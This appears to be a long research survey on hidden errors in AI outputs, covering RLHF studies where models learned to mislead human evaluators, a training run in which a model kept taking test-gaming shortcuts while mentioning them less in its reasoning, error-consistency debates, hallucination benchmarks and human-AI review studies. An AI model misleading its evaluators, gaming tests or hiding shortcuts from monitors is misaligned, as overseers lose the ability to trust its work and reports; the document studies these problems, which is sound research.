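Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The share of errors that evaluators caught fell from 59 to 35 per cent in the first case, from 53 to 30 per cent in the second and from 70 to 52 per cent in the third. When the reward came from evaluated arguments, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. A developer who measured progress by approval would have concluded that all three models had improved.

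The last column counts only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. On the passages, where each question had only one wrong option, the model must have picked the same wrong option both times. People accepted it more often after training because the argument for it had changed. This is much better evidence for the strong claim than a rise in approval would be.

After training, the arguments contradicted themselves less and their invented evidence was more believable. The faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests the evaluators wrote. Some of this is still filtering, because a self-contradiction is a visible error. The two claims overlap here, since a model can make a wrong answer more convincing just by removing its visible flaws.

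The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model's training as before it. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators made more errors after training, depending on the set-up, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also tried to find the faulty programs with a probe of the model's activations. A similar probe had reached an AUROC of 0.99 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The method did little better than guessing on the programs from the new experiment. A probe that detects planted flaws may therefore miss errors that arise from ordinary training.

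### Faults in the training

Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that during training the model received only roughly the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received no passage and scored each argument from only the question and the two options.

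A model in this position can learn only to sound right. In the reruns by Chandna and colleagues, the trained models chose the same letter for about 98 per cent of the questions, whatever the question was, and argued for it.

The team then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed at about 50 in the original experiment. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. That pattern therefore depended on the model or the prompt as well as on the missing text.

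The programming task had a milder form of the same problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which would be harder to read whether or not the reward favoured hiding errors.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing passages were part of the design, because real raters with little time can't check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues object that the 2024 paper never mentions this choice, and that the judges in the earlier work it followed had other information. Both points have some force. Raters often can't check what they read, but a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to hide the text from the model as well as from the raters.

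In the worked example, a reward model can score correct answers above those with hidden errors only when it has the passage. The two experiments are therefore more compatible than the dispute suggests, because training made answers more persuasive when the reward had no access to the facts and more accurate when it did.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups, because their computing budget was small, and they did not repeat the human study. The model in their corrected version was still wrong on 28 per cent of questions, and nobody measured how convincing those wrong answers were. They also accept the general argument, saying that systems in public use have learned to mislead people after training on feedback from users who, unlike paid raters, simply react to answers they wanted for themselves.

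The 2024 experiment is good evidence that the strong claim can hold when the reward can't detect errors, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens in ordinary training. Its models were also far weaker than today's, and how errors change as models become more capable is a separate question.

### Rewarding correct results

If approval is the problem, developers can reward correctness instead. Wen and colleagues trained a comparison model on the true reward. It became more accurate, and its errors misled people far less often than those of the models trained on substitutes for that reward. In the table of invented approval rates, this is like lowering the rate for hidden errors almost to zero.

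Developers already reward code that passes its tests, and in mathematics they can check a final answer or a formal proof. Such rewards can only penalize errors that the check detects. The programming experiment rewarded a model for passing two simple tests, and the trained model produced faulty programs that people accepted more often. The true reward in that task differed only in requiring a program to pass all of the benchmark's tests. A program that uses "≤" for "<" can still earn full marks if no test covers the boundary, and most names and dates in ordinary prose have no automatic test.

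Grading against a checklist is a compromise between approval and a test. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) trained models on how well their answers met a list of specific requirements. On most benchmarks, this worked better than training on other automatic scores. Training on one leading reward model did much better on the AlpacaEval benchmark but made results worse on IFEval and FollowBench. The benchmarks did not measure hidden errors. A checklist should help most with omissions, since a grader who has to look for each item will notice when one is missing. It would help less with a wrong dose if the item only requires the answer to give a dose.

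### Training for answers that are easy to check

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. In a prover-verifier game, one model writes solutions and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell right ones from wrong ones. The writer earns a reward for convincing the verifier. On its own, this reward would create the pressure that the argument warns about. To counter it, the writer also plays a dishonest role, arguing for wrong answers, and the verifier trains on these attempts too. Over several rounds, the tricks that work on the verifier should become rarer.

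The method reduced accuracy. In an earlier study by Kirchner and colleagues, a model trained this way solved about 60 per cent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by dividing the work between two models, a solver and a translator. The solver is trained only to get correct answers. The translator then rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's final answer.

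Kim and Lee prove that if the game reaches its equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts all of its correct solutions and rejects every wrong one. Real training only approximates that equilibrium. In their experiment, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time on new problems.

| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
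| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained by a version of the older method | 22.3% |

Separating the two jobs evidently preserved accuracy. The comparison with the older method is less certain because the single model wrote no reasoning before its solution, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have lowered its score. They did not test whether people could check the rewritten solutions more easily.

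The human test matters because the translator also keeps the solver's errors, and 43 per cent of the final answers were still wrong. Kim and Lee observed that the solutions became shorter and better structured as training went on. A clear layout can help a reader find the faulty step, but it can also make a wrong solution look more trustworthy. The dishonest translator needed more training in the second round to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests the verifier had become harder to fool. However, the verifier was a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and changes that help it detect errors may not help a person do so.

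### Training on a model's written reasoning

Reviewers can also search a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but training can make those signs disappear. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about the effects of training that puts direct pressure on the reasoning. Google looked at how often a model took shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, and how often it mentioned them. For example, a model might write code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected results.

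The evidence comes from a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If those signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

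In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention shortcuts less in the other run.

The run illustrates the selection argument in a recent model, though it did not involve plausible substitutions or human raters. Training acted on what the grader could see, and the model wrote less about shortcuts but kept taking them. A reviewer who relied on its written reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

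Not all training makes errors harder to see. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such findings are most convincing when evaluators examine what the models did as well as what they wrote.

Researchers are also starting to measure the training pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which features of training make a given trait more or less common in a model. Hidden errors would be a natural trait to study this way, provided researchers know the right answers and don't have to rely on raters to find the errors.

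## Whether more capable models make more errors of the hidden kind

More capable models generally make fewer errors, but hidden errors could still be a growing problem. They could become more numerous, they could become a larger share of all errors, or more of them could get past reviewers. One of these measures can rise while another falls.

### Share, number and escapes

In an invented example, an old model makes 10 visible and 10 hidden errors per 100 tasks, and its successor makes 1 visible and 7 hidden errors. For both models, reviewers catch 95 per cent of the visible errors and 40 per cent of the hidden ones.

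| Per 100 tasks | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 10 | 1 |
| Hidden errors | 10 | 7 |
| Hidden errors as a share of all errors | 50% | 87.5% |
| Visible errors that escape | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Hidden errors that escape | 6 | 4.2 |
| All escaped errors | 6.5 | 4.25 |

With the new model, the hidden share of errors rises from 50 to 87.5 per cent and the reviewers' overall catch rate falls from 67.5 to 47 per cent, but users end up with about a third fewer wrong results. Someone who knew only the hidden share might well choose the worse model.

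This gain disappears if reviewers become careless enough. If they catch a share c of the hidden errors, the number of the new model's errors that escape is 0.05 + 7 × (1 − c). This exceeds the old model's 6.5 when c is below about 7.9 per cent. A user who stops checking altogether lets all 8 errors through. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people might stop checking facts once AI is accurate often enough, and the low-prevalence effect also tends to lower the catch rate. Better checking tools would raise it, and at a catch rate of 60 per cent only 2.85 errors would escape.

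Greater use can also cancel the gain. If people give the new model over 53 per cent more tasks than the old one (6.5 / 4.25 = 1.53), the total number of escaped errors rises, even though each task is less likely to go wrong. A smaller increase in use is enough if the catch rate for hidden errors also falls. At a catch rate of 25 per cent, 5.3 errors escape per 100 tasks, and 23 per cent more use cancels the gain. The extra tasks also produce more correct results, and people might have made more errors doing the work themselves.

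How many hidden errors a user encounters also depends on what they use the model for. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2 failures a year, ten times as many as removing 100 of those rare faults. Similarly, a model that makes fewer hidden errors on a benchmark could make more of them for a particular user if its remaining errors fall in that user's line of work. People may also trust a better model with harder tasks, in which case the two models' error rates per 100 tasks are not directly comparable.

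### The models of 2020 to 2023

The best-known evidence that wrong answers replace visible failures comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which appeared in Nature. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The models had to do five kinds of task:

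- add numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscramble words of up to 20 letters
- name the largest city within a given distance of another place
- answer multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level
- rearrange information, for example by shortening the keynote talks in a conference timetable and moving everything else forward

Zhou and colleagues put each question in 15 different wordings and collected about 4.2 million responses, which a program sorted into correct, avoidant and incorrect. "Avoidant" was a broad category. It included refusals and hedging, but also text that was no answer at all, which would otherwise count as a breakdown. A user can see both kinds of failure, so the ratio

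i / (a + i)

where i is the number of incorrect responses and a the number of avoidant ones, is a rough measure of how much of a model's failure is hidden. Suppose an early model gives 20 correct, 60 avoidant and 20 incorrect responses per 100 questions, and a later one gives 50, 5 and 45. The ratio rises from 25 to 90 per cent. The later model is right more than twice as often, but it is also wrong more than twice as often.

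Between the smallest version of GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, a version trained with human feedback, avoidance fell drastically and incorrect answers increasingly replaced it. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5 and almost disappeared with GPT-4. The LLaMA models showed a smaller change in the same direction. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* quotes José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, who summed up the result as "more correct, but also more incorrect". Wrong answers from these models therefore grew in number as well as in share.

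This is less alarming than it sounds, for two reasons. First, much of the early models' avoidance came from failing to treat the prompt as a question, as when a model responded to a sum with unrelated text, rather than from caution. Zhou and colleagues themselves point out that nobody relied on such models for addition. Second, some incorrect answers are easy to detect. Anyone can check an unscrambled word by comparing the letters, although a wrong city name looks as plausible as the right one.

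The results on difficulty are more worrying for a reviewer. Models got more answers wrong on questions that people find hard, but they rarely declined to answer those questions more often than easier ones. They also kept failing on some easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. Apart from the easier science questions, there was hardly any difficulty level at which a user could safely skip checking the answers.

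To see whether people could make up for this, the researchers asked participants hired online, most of them not experts, to mark model responses as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or to say they were unsure. The participants rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to a wider range of anagrams, which are both simple to verify. On other questions they often accepted wrong answers, even when they could recognize the question as hard. Futurism puts the participants' error rate at 10 to 40 per cent, but that range doesn't separate wrong answers accepted from right answers rejected, so it can't be converted into a catch rate. The main results also break down the participants' errors by question difficulty, not by model, so they don't show whether the later models' errors were harder to catch.

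### Size and instruction training

Between 2020 and 2023, developers made their models larger and trained them to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues separated the effects of these changes with nine pairs of models, six from BLOOM and three from LLaMA 2. The models in each pair had the same size and pretraining, but only one was trained to follow instructions. They added the other models whose training computation was known, including the original GPT-3 models.

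Instruction training had a larger effect than model size on how often models avoided questions. Models with instruction training avoided far fewer questions and gave many more incorrect answers than models without it. Among the models without instruction training, the larger ones gave more correct answers but also considerably more incorrect ones, and wrong answers made up a larger share of their failures. Among the models with instruction training, incorrect answers did not become less frequent as size increased.

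Training on human approval can't explain all of this, because the BLOOM models showed the same general pattern after learning to follow instructions from a large collection of written tasks, without human ratings. Learning that a question calls for an answer may be enough to make a model give wrong answers where it once produced irrelevant text. Penalizing hedging afterwards, as many developers did at the time, would strengthen the effect.

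Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length, as most leading models since then do. Their study is therefore good evidence about how the first generations of chatbots developed, but not about whether the trend continued.

### Whether newer models decline more often

The best recent figures come from a benchmark published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It consists of difficult factual questions on subjects including law, health, business and software. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining. The net score runs from −100 to 100, with 0 meaning that right and wrong answers are equally common. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. This is almost the ratio that Zhou and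 colleagues used, except that partial answers count along with refusals.

Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which means they were wrong almost as often as they were right. By the spring of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top score of 33, and around September GPT-6 Astra led with 44. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

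A net score combines accuracy with caution, but the two can be separated by subtracting the net score from the percentage of right answers, which gives the percentage of wrong ones. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the calculation uses its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11 per cent. The results are rounded.

| Model and question set | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong answers among all not right |
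|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, original set | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, original set | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, revised set | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, revised set | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 behaved much like the later models in the Nature study. When it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one six times out of seven, while Gemini 4 Carbon did so one time in nine. The change of questions doesn't explain the difference, because Claude Fable 5.1 got similar results on both sets. Someone who uses Fable 5.1 instead of Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Which model is better for that person depends on how well they can check the answers.

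Newer models differ in how often they avoid answering. Some of the latest decline far more readily than GPT-4 did, while others, including the most accurate one on this benchmark, still usually guess. OpenAI's two models from 2025 differed just as widely on SimpleQA. Developers evidently have a good deal of control over this, and greater capability did not make the loss of avoidance between 2020 and 2023 inevitable.

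A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, because a model can reach one by declining to answer nearly every question. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate on the original questions was 1 per cent, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The lowest rate on the revised set, Gemini 4 Argon's 4 per cent, also needs to be read together with the model's accuracy.

These percentages also don't measure how often users will meet a wrong answer. Zhao distinguishes tests designed to find faults, which deliberately use hard cases, from tests designed to estimate how often a system will fail in ordinary use. Benchmarks made of difficult questions are closer to the first type. No one showed these answers to readers, either. A wrong answer to a question about a statute or drug is probably another statute or drug, and so a plausible substitution, but the benchmark records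 only that it was wrong.

### Whether a model repeats its errors

Another line of research asks whether capable models make the same error each time or a different one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know how very capable systems will fail. Such a system might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might behave erratically and cause something more like an industrial accident. They divided the errors of existing models into two parts:

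error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer. Variance measures how far its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same error and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

For a multiple-choice question about the year of the Chernobyl disaster, with the options 1984 to 1987, the right answer becomes a list with 1 for 1986 and 0 for the other years. The average answer is the list of the model's probabilities for the four options. Bias² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and variance is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic version for their main results on multiple-choice questions, but found similar patterns with this simpler one.

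| Chance of 1986 | Chance of wrong years | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1985: 90% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| 10% | 1984, 1985 and 1987: 30% each | 1.08 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 90% | 1985: 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The first two models are wrong equally often, but the second has a higher error-incoherence because it spreads its errors over three years. The third has the highest error-incoherence, although it is nearly always right. Its average answer is close to the truth, so it has little bias, and almost all of its small error is variance.

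The researchers measured this for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, collecting at least 30 answers per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how a model would behave in situations relevant to safety, such as being disconnected. For each attempted repair, they recorded which automated tests it passed.

Their firmest result is that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more its errors varied from one attempt to the next. Long reasoning is also a sign of a hard question, so they split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence. This controls for difficulty fairly well, though it doesn't prove that length causes the inconsistency. A long argument may be able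 to justify more of the options than a short one, whoever makes it.

Deliberately giving a model more room to reason had a different and much smaller effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence in every model tested except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers worked better. For o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same.

The results on size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general knowledge, but Llama 3's errors on hard questions did not become less consistent with size. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of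 a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as these models grew, so they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects first to the word "incoherent". In ordinary language, an incoherent agent undermines its own plans. In the study, a model is more incoherent when variance makes up a larger share of its error, however small the total error is. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent even though it almost never fails. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent.

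RobertM also argues that the abstract stressed the results that suited its thesis. The abstract says larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in most experiments their errors became more consistent with size or did not change. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. RobertM thinks neither these results nor the opposite ones could support conclusions about the dangers of superintelligent systems, but accepts that the study could have honestly reported the finding on length.

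In a reply, the research team conceded part of this. They agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. In the revised version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" and call the finding on long tasks their most robust. One of them continued to defend the measure itself, arguing that RobertM's imaginary model would be a better one to have because any unwanted goal it pursued would change from one run to the next.

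Other critics accept the measurements but question the conclusions drawn from them. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single number combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* takes the observation about scattered errors seriously but rejects the researchers' conclusion about governance.

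RobertM's criticism of the results on size seems right, and the revised wording largely reflects it. The finding on length still stands, at least as a correlation. It is also more relevant to reviewers, because people increasingly give models tasks that take hundreds of steps.

### Why an inconsistent error can still be hidden

It would be natural to assume that erratic errors are easier to notice than systematic ones. But consistency is a property of many outputs, and a reader usually sees one. All three models in the Chernobyl table sometimes answer "1985", and the answer looks the same whether the model gives it nine times in ten or one time in ten. The two distinctions are independent of each other:

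| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | A program that crashes on every run | Chicago as Obama's birthplace in every reply |
| Inconsistent | Different nonsense in every reply | A different wrong birthday in every reply |

A rise in error-incoherence is no evidence that errors are becoming easier to see. In the multiple-choice questions in the study by Hägele and colleagues, every wrong answer is another option from the same list, so every error is a plausible substitution, whatever the model's error-incoherence. In the software tasks, an error was visible to anyone who ran the benchmark's tests and possibly to nobody else.

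Inconsistency gives a reviewer one extra chance to catch an error, because consistency sampling may expose it. But people are least likely to ask for a second attempt on the tasks where errors vary most. Asking again for a date takes seconds, but repeating an agent's hours-long task may take as long as the first run, and the two results may also differ in many harmless ways. If the agent has already sent the emails or changed the database, a second run may be impossible. Hägele and colleagues similarly note that averaging several attempts is impractical when actions can't be undone.

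Inconsistent errors may also be harder for the public to discover. If a model gives every user Sydney as the capital of Australia, one attentive user can report the error, and the developer can reproduce it and look for its cause. If each user gets a different wrong date, users can't confirm each other's reports.

### What nobody has measured

No study described here has both tracked the mix of visible and hidden errors from 2023 models to 2026 models and measured how many got past reviewers. The indirect evidence suggests that visible breakdowns have become rare. GPT-3 often answered Jones and Steinhardt's prompts with gibberish, and no developer would release such a model today. Hidden errors therefore probably make up a larger share of the remaining wrong answers. On difficult factual questions, however, the best models now give fewer wrong answers than their predecessors did a year earlier,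 and some decline instead of guessing. This is closer to the invented example, where hidden errors grew as a share of wrong answers but fell in number, than to the trend from 2020 to 2023, when both the share and the number rose.

Other tasks may not follow the same pattern. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a study of one hidden error, in which a model's summary makes a broader claim than the research it summarizes. Newer models such as ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse than older ones. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to overgeneralize from their training texts, and that people who rate answers may prefer ones that sound widely applicable. Both models are now old, so the finding doesn't show how current ones behave, but it does show that a newer model can make more hidden errors of one kind while improving in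 general. The vision-language models in the study of scanned archives are a similar case.

The number of escaped errors is the least certain of the three quantities. The human part of the Nature study used models that are now more than three years old, and the experiments with programmers and teachers each tested a single set of outputs, so none of them compares model generations. Automated checkers have improved quickly over the same period, which could reduce escaped errors even if human readers have become less careful.

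Researchers could measure all three quantities directly by giving the same tasks to models from several years and having experts with the correct answers label every error as visible or hidden. Reviewers would then check the outputs without knowing which model produced them. Each reviewer would need to see outputs from only one model, in their natural proportions, because mixing models would conceal any tendency to check less when errors are rare. Labelling would be the main expense. The experiment would also have to include long tasks, where errors vary most between attempts and an expert may need hours to show that a result is wrong.

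## Ways of reviewing that catch plausible errors

A plausible substitution looks right, so a reviewer can find it only by comparing the output with something else. Suppose, as before, that a model restates a clinic's protocol with 500 mg of amoxicillin instead of 250 mg. A nurse who checks the protocol will see the error at once. Asking the model again will reveal the error only if the model sometimes gives 250 mg. A program that checks whether capsules come in that strength will accept both doses. A pharmacist who knows the drug but not the protocol may see nothing odd about 500 mg.

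| Compare the output with | Errors this can catch | Errors this misses |
|---|---|---|
| The source | Wrong names, numbers and quotations | Errors in the source itself |
| More answers from the same model | Errors that vary between attempts | Errors the model makes every time |
| A test or recalculation | Wrong results in the cases tested | Errors in other cases, or in the requirement |
| The rules of formal proof | Invalid steps | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
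| Another reviewer's judgement | Errors only one of the two would make | Errors both would make |

### Checking the source

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many said they already compare AI output with other online resources. Another website may repeat the same error, though, and a survey can't measure how many errors people catch this way.

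In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) measured how much each look at the source helps a reviewer, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer instead of people. Each one-page brief contained nine figures, which were the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's official filing at a time. Each faulty brief had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period, another company's figure or two swapped digits, so most of the errors were plausible substitutions.

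With no lookups, the reviewer caught none of the errors. It caught 32 per cent with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all with nine, which was enough to check every figure. Each of these rates comes from only 25 faulty briefs. When the reviewer had at least one lookup, it caught 89 per cent of the figures taken from another company, compared with 44 to 67 per cent of the other kinds of error. A figure copied from another company appears twice in the brief, which may have made it easier to spot.

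Checking each item in the output against the source won't reveal an omission. To notice that the clinic's allergy warning is missing, the nurse has to read the protocol and look for each instruction in the output.

### Repeated answers, tests and proofs

Consistency sampling is useful when no source is at hand, but some errors recur in almost every sample. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 9 billion parameters that judged whether AI agents had secretly pursued a harmful task. The model gave the same verdict five times for 62 per cent of the cases. Agreement among its answers had an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

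A test catches an error only if it covers a case the error affects. In the coding-agent experiment, most of the programmers who missed silent defects had run checks that could not have exposed them.

Developers can also prevent some wrong numbers by having ordinary code calculate them. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out social science studies in two set-ups, with 100 runs of each. In the first, the model wrote its own code and moved from one stage to the next without approval. In the second, fixed programs prepared the data and calculated the results, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish.

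Expert reviewers found critical failures in 72 per cent of the runs in the first set-up and 16 per cent in the second. The share of runs whose reported results were consistent with the underlying calculations rose from 29 to 78 per cent. The main comparison can't separate the effect of the fixed code from that of the human approval, but 80 further runs suggest that both helped. A correct calculation can still use an unsuitable method, and only 65 per cent of runs in the second set-up used a credible method for establishing cause and effect.

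A formal proof is a stricter check than any set of tests. A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step follows from the earlier ones, but it can't check whether the statement is the one its author meant to prove. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement. Someone still has to review the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof but may not be easy to judge. Assertions are also short formal statements, and programmers missed about half of the wrong ones.

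### People and models as joint reviewers

A second reviewer adds most when the two reviewers make different errors. Shi and colleagues tested this with 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items included factual questions, conversations in which an AI might be deceiving its user, and instructions that a household robot should perhaps refuse. The 416 participants gave 35,613 judgements, three for each item in each of three conditions. The most common of the three answers counted as the human answer.

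Without assistance, people answered correctly 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 12.7 per cent of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, while the reverse was true on 15.5 per cent. Someone who always chose the better of the two answers would have been right 78 per cent of the time. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and another model, Gemini 3 Flash. A person was therefore a more useful partner for either model than the other model was, despite being slightly less accurate.

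But nobody knows in advance which answer is better. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and answer sources to choose between the human and the model. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the more accurate source alone.

They also tried two ways of helping people. In the first, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and the person chose one. In the second, Gemini divided the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table compares human accuracy on items the corresponding model got right when working alone with human accuracy on items it got wrong. The figures for items the model got right are calculated from the other results.

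| | All items | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance, items sorted by Sonnet's answers | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| List of answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| No assistance, items sorted by Gemini's answers | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Question divided by Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people did better where the model was right and much worse where it was wrong. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would have missed the second effect, which matters most for review.

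Giving people a list of alternative answers did not solve the problem. On the deception task, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time. Dividing the question into parts had a different weakness, because the model filled in most of the parts itself, including 96 per cent of them on questions about different cultures.

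For one question, people had to name a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. One of three unassisted people found the answer, Nicolas Winding Refn. Three others had help from Gemini. Each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and arrived at a different wrong director, who was a plausible substitution for Refn.

These comparisons are observational, since the researchers collected the three conditions in separate studies and their records don't show random assignment. But a less able group would probably have done worse on both kinds of item, so differences between the groups don't easily explain the pattern. The assistants also differed from the models used to sort the items. For two of the datasets, only the sorting models could search the web. On one of these, a set of factual questions, the list of answers lowered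 human accuracy by 26 points, perhaps because nobody had looked the answers up.

### An assistant that quotes the documents

A study of court work had a more encouraging result. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant the plaintiff a default judgment, but staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, staff spend about four minutes on each debt collection case, and the files average 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. It found that 4 per cent should have been rejected and another 10 per cent contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the award.

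They built an assistant that finds its evidence before it writes an answer:

1. It retrieves the pages most relevant to a requirement.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotations and tables from those pages.
3. A program looks for each one in the original filing, replaces it with the exact text and discards any it can't find.
4. The model uses what is left to recommend whether the requirement is satisfied, with a short explanation.

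The reviewer can then open the page with the quotation highlighted. This prevents invented quotations, but a real quotation may still be irrelevant, or another page may contradict it.

Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, allowing up to ten minutes per case. On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26 per cent faster at judging each requirement.

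By a rough estimate from the published rates, the share of defects the students caught across all the requirements rose from about 75 to 84 per cent, while their false alarm rate fell from about 11 to 6 per cent. Since both rates improved, the students had not just become more willing to approve or reject claims. However, the estimate rests on only 89 defects, and six of the eight additional catches concerned one requirement, that the plaintiff must not request more than the original complaint asked for. The defects were also in the plaintiffs' filings and were not errors by a model.

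### Why the two studies differ

Much of the difference may come from the assistant's accuracy. The court assistant was right about 93 per cent of the time, while the models in the complementarity study were right about 65 per cent of the time. In that study, the list of answers raised human accuracy by 7.3 points where the model was right and lowered it by 16.1 points where the model was wrong. If an assistant that is right 93 per cent of the time had the same effects, overall accuracy would change by

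0.93 × 7.3 − 0.07 × 16.1 = 5.7 points

This is close to the 5.3 points in the court study, so the students could have gained about as much from an equally accurate assistant that gave no quotations. They also sometimes relied too much on the assistant they had. When it was wrong, students who used it tended to do slightly worse than those who worked alone, although they still caught most of its mistakes.

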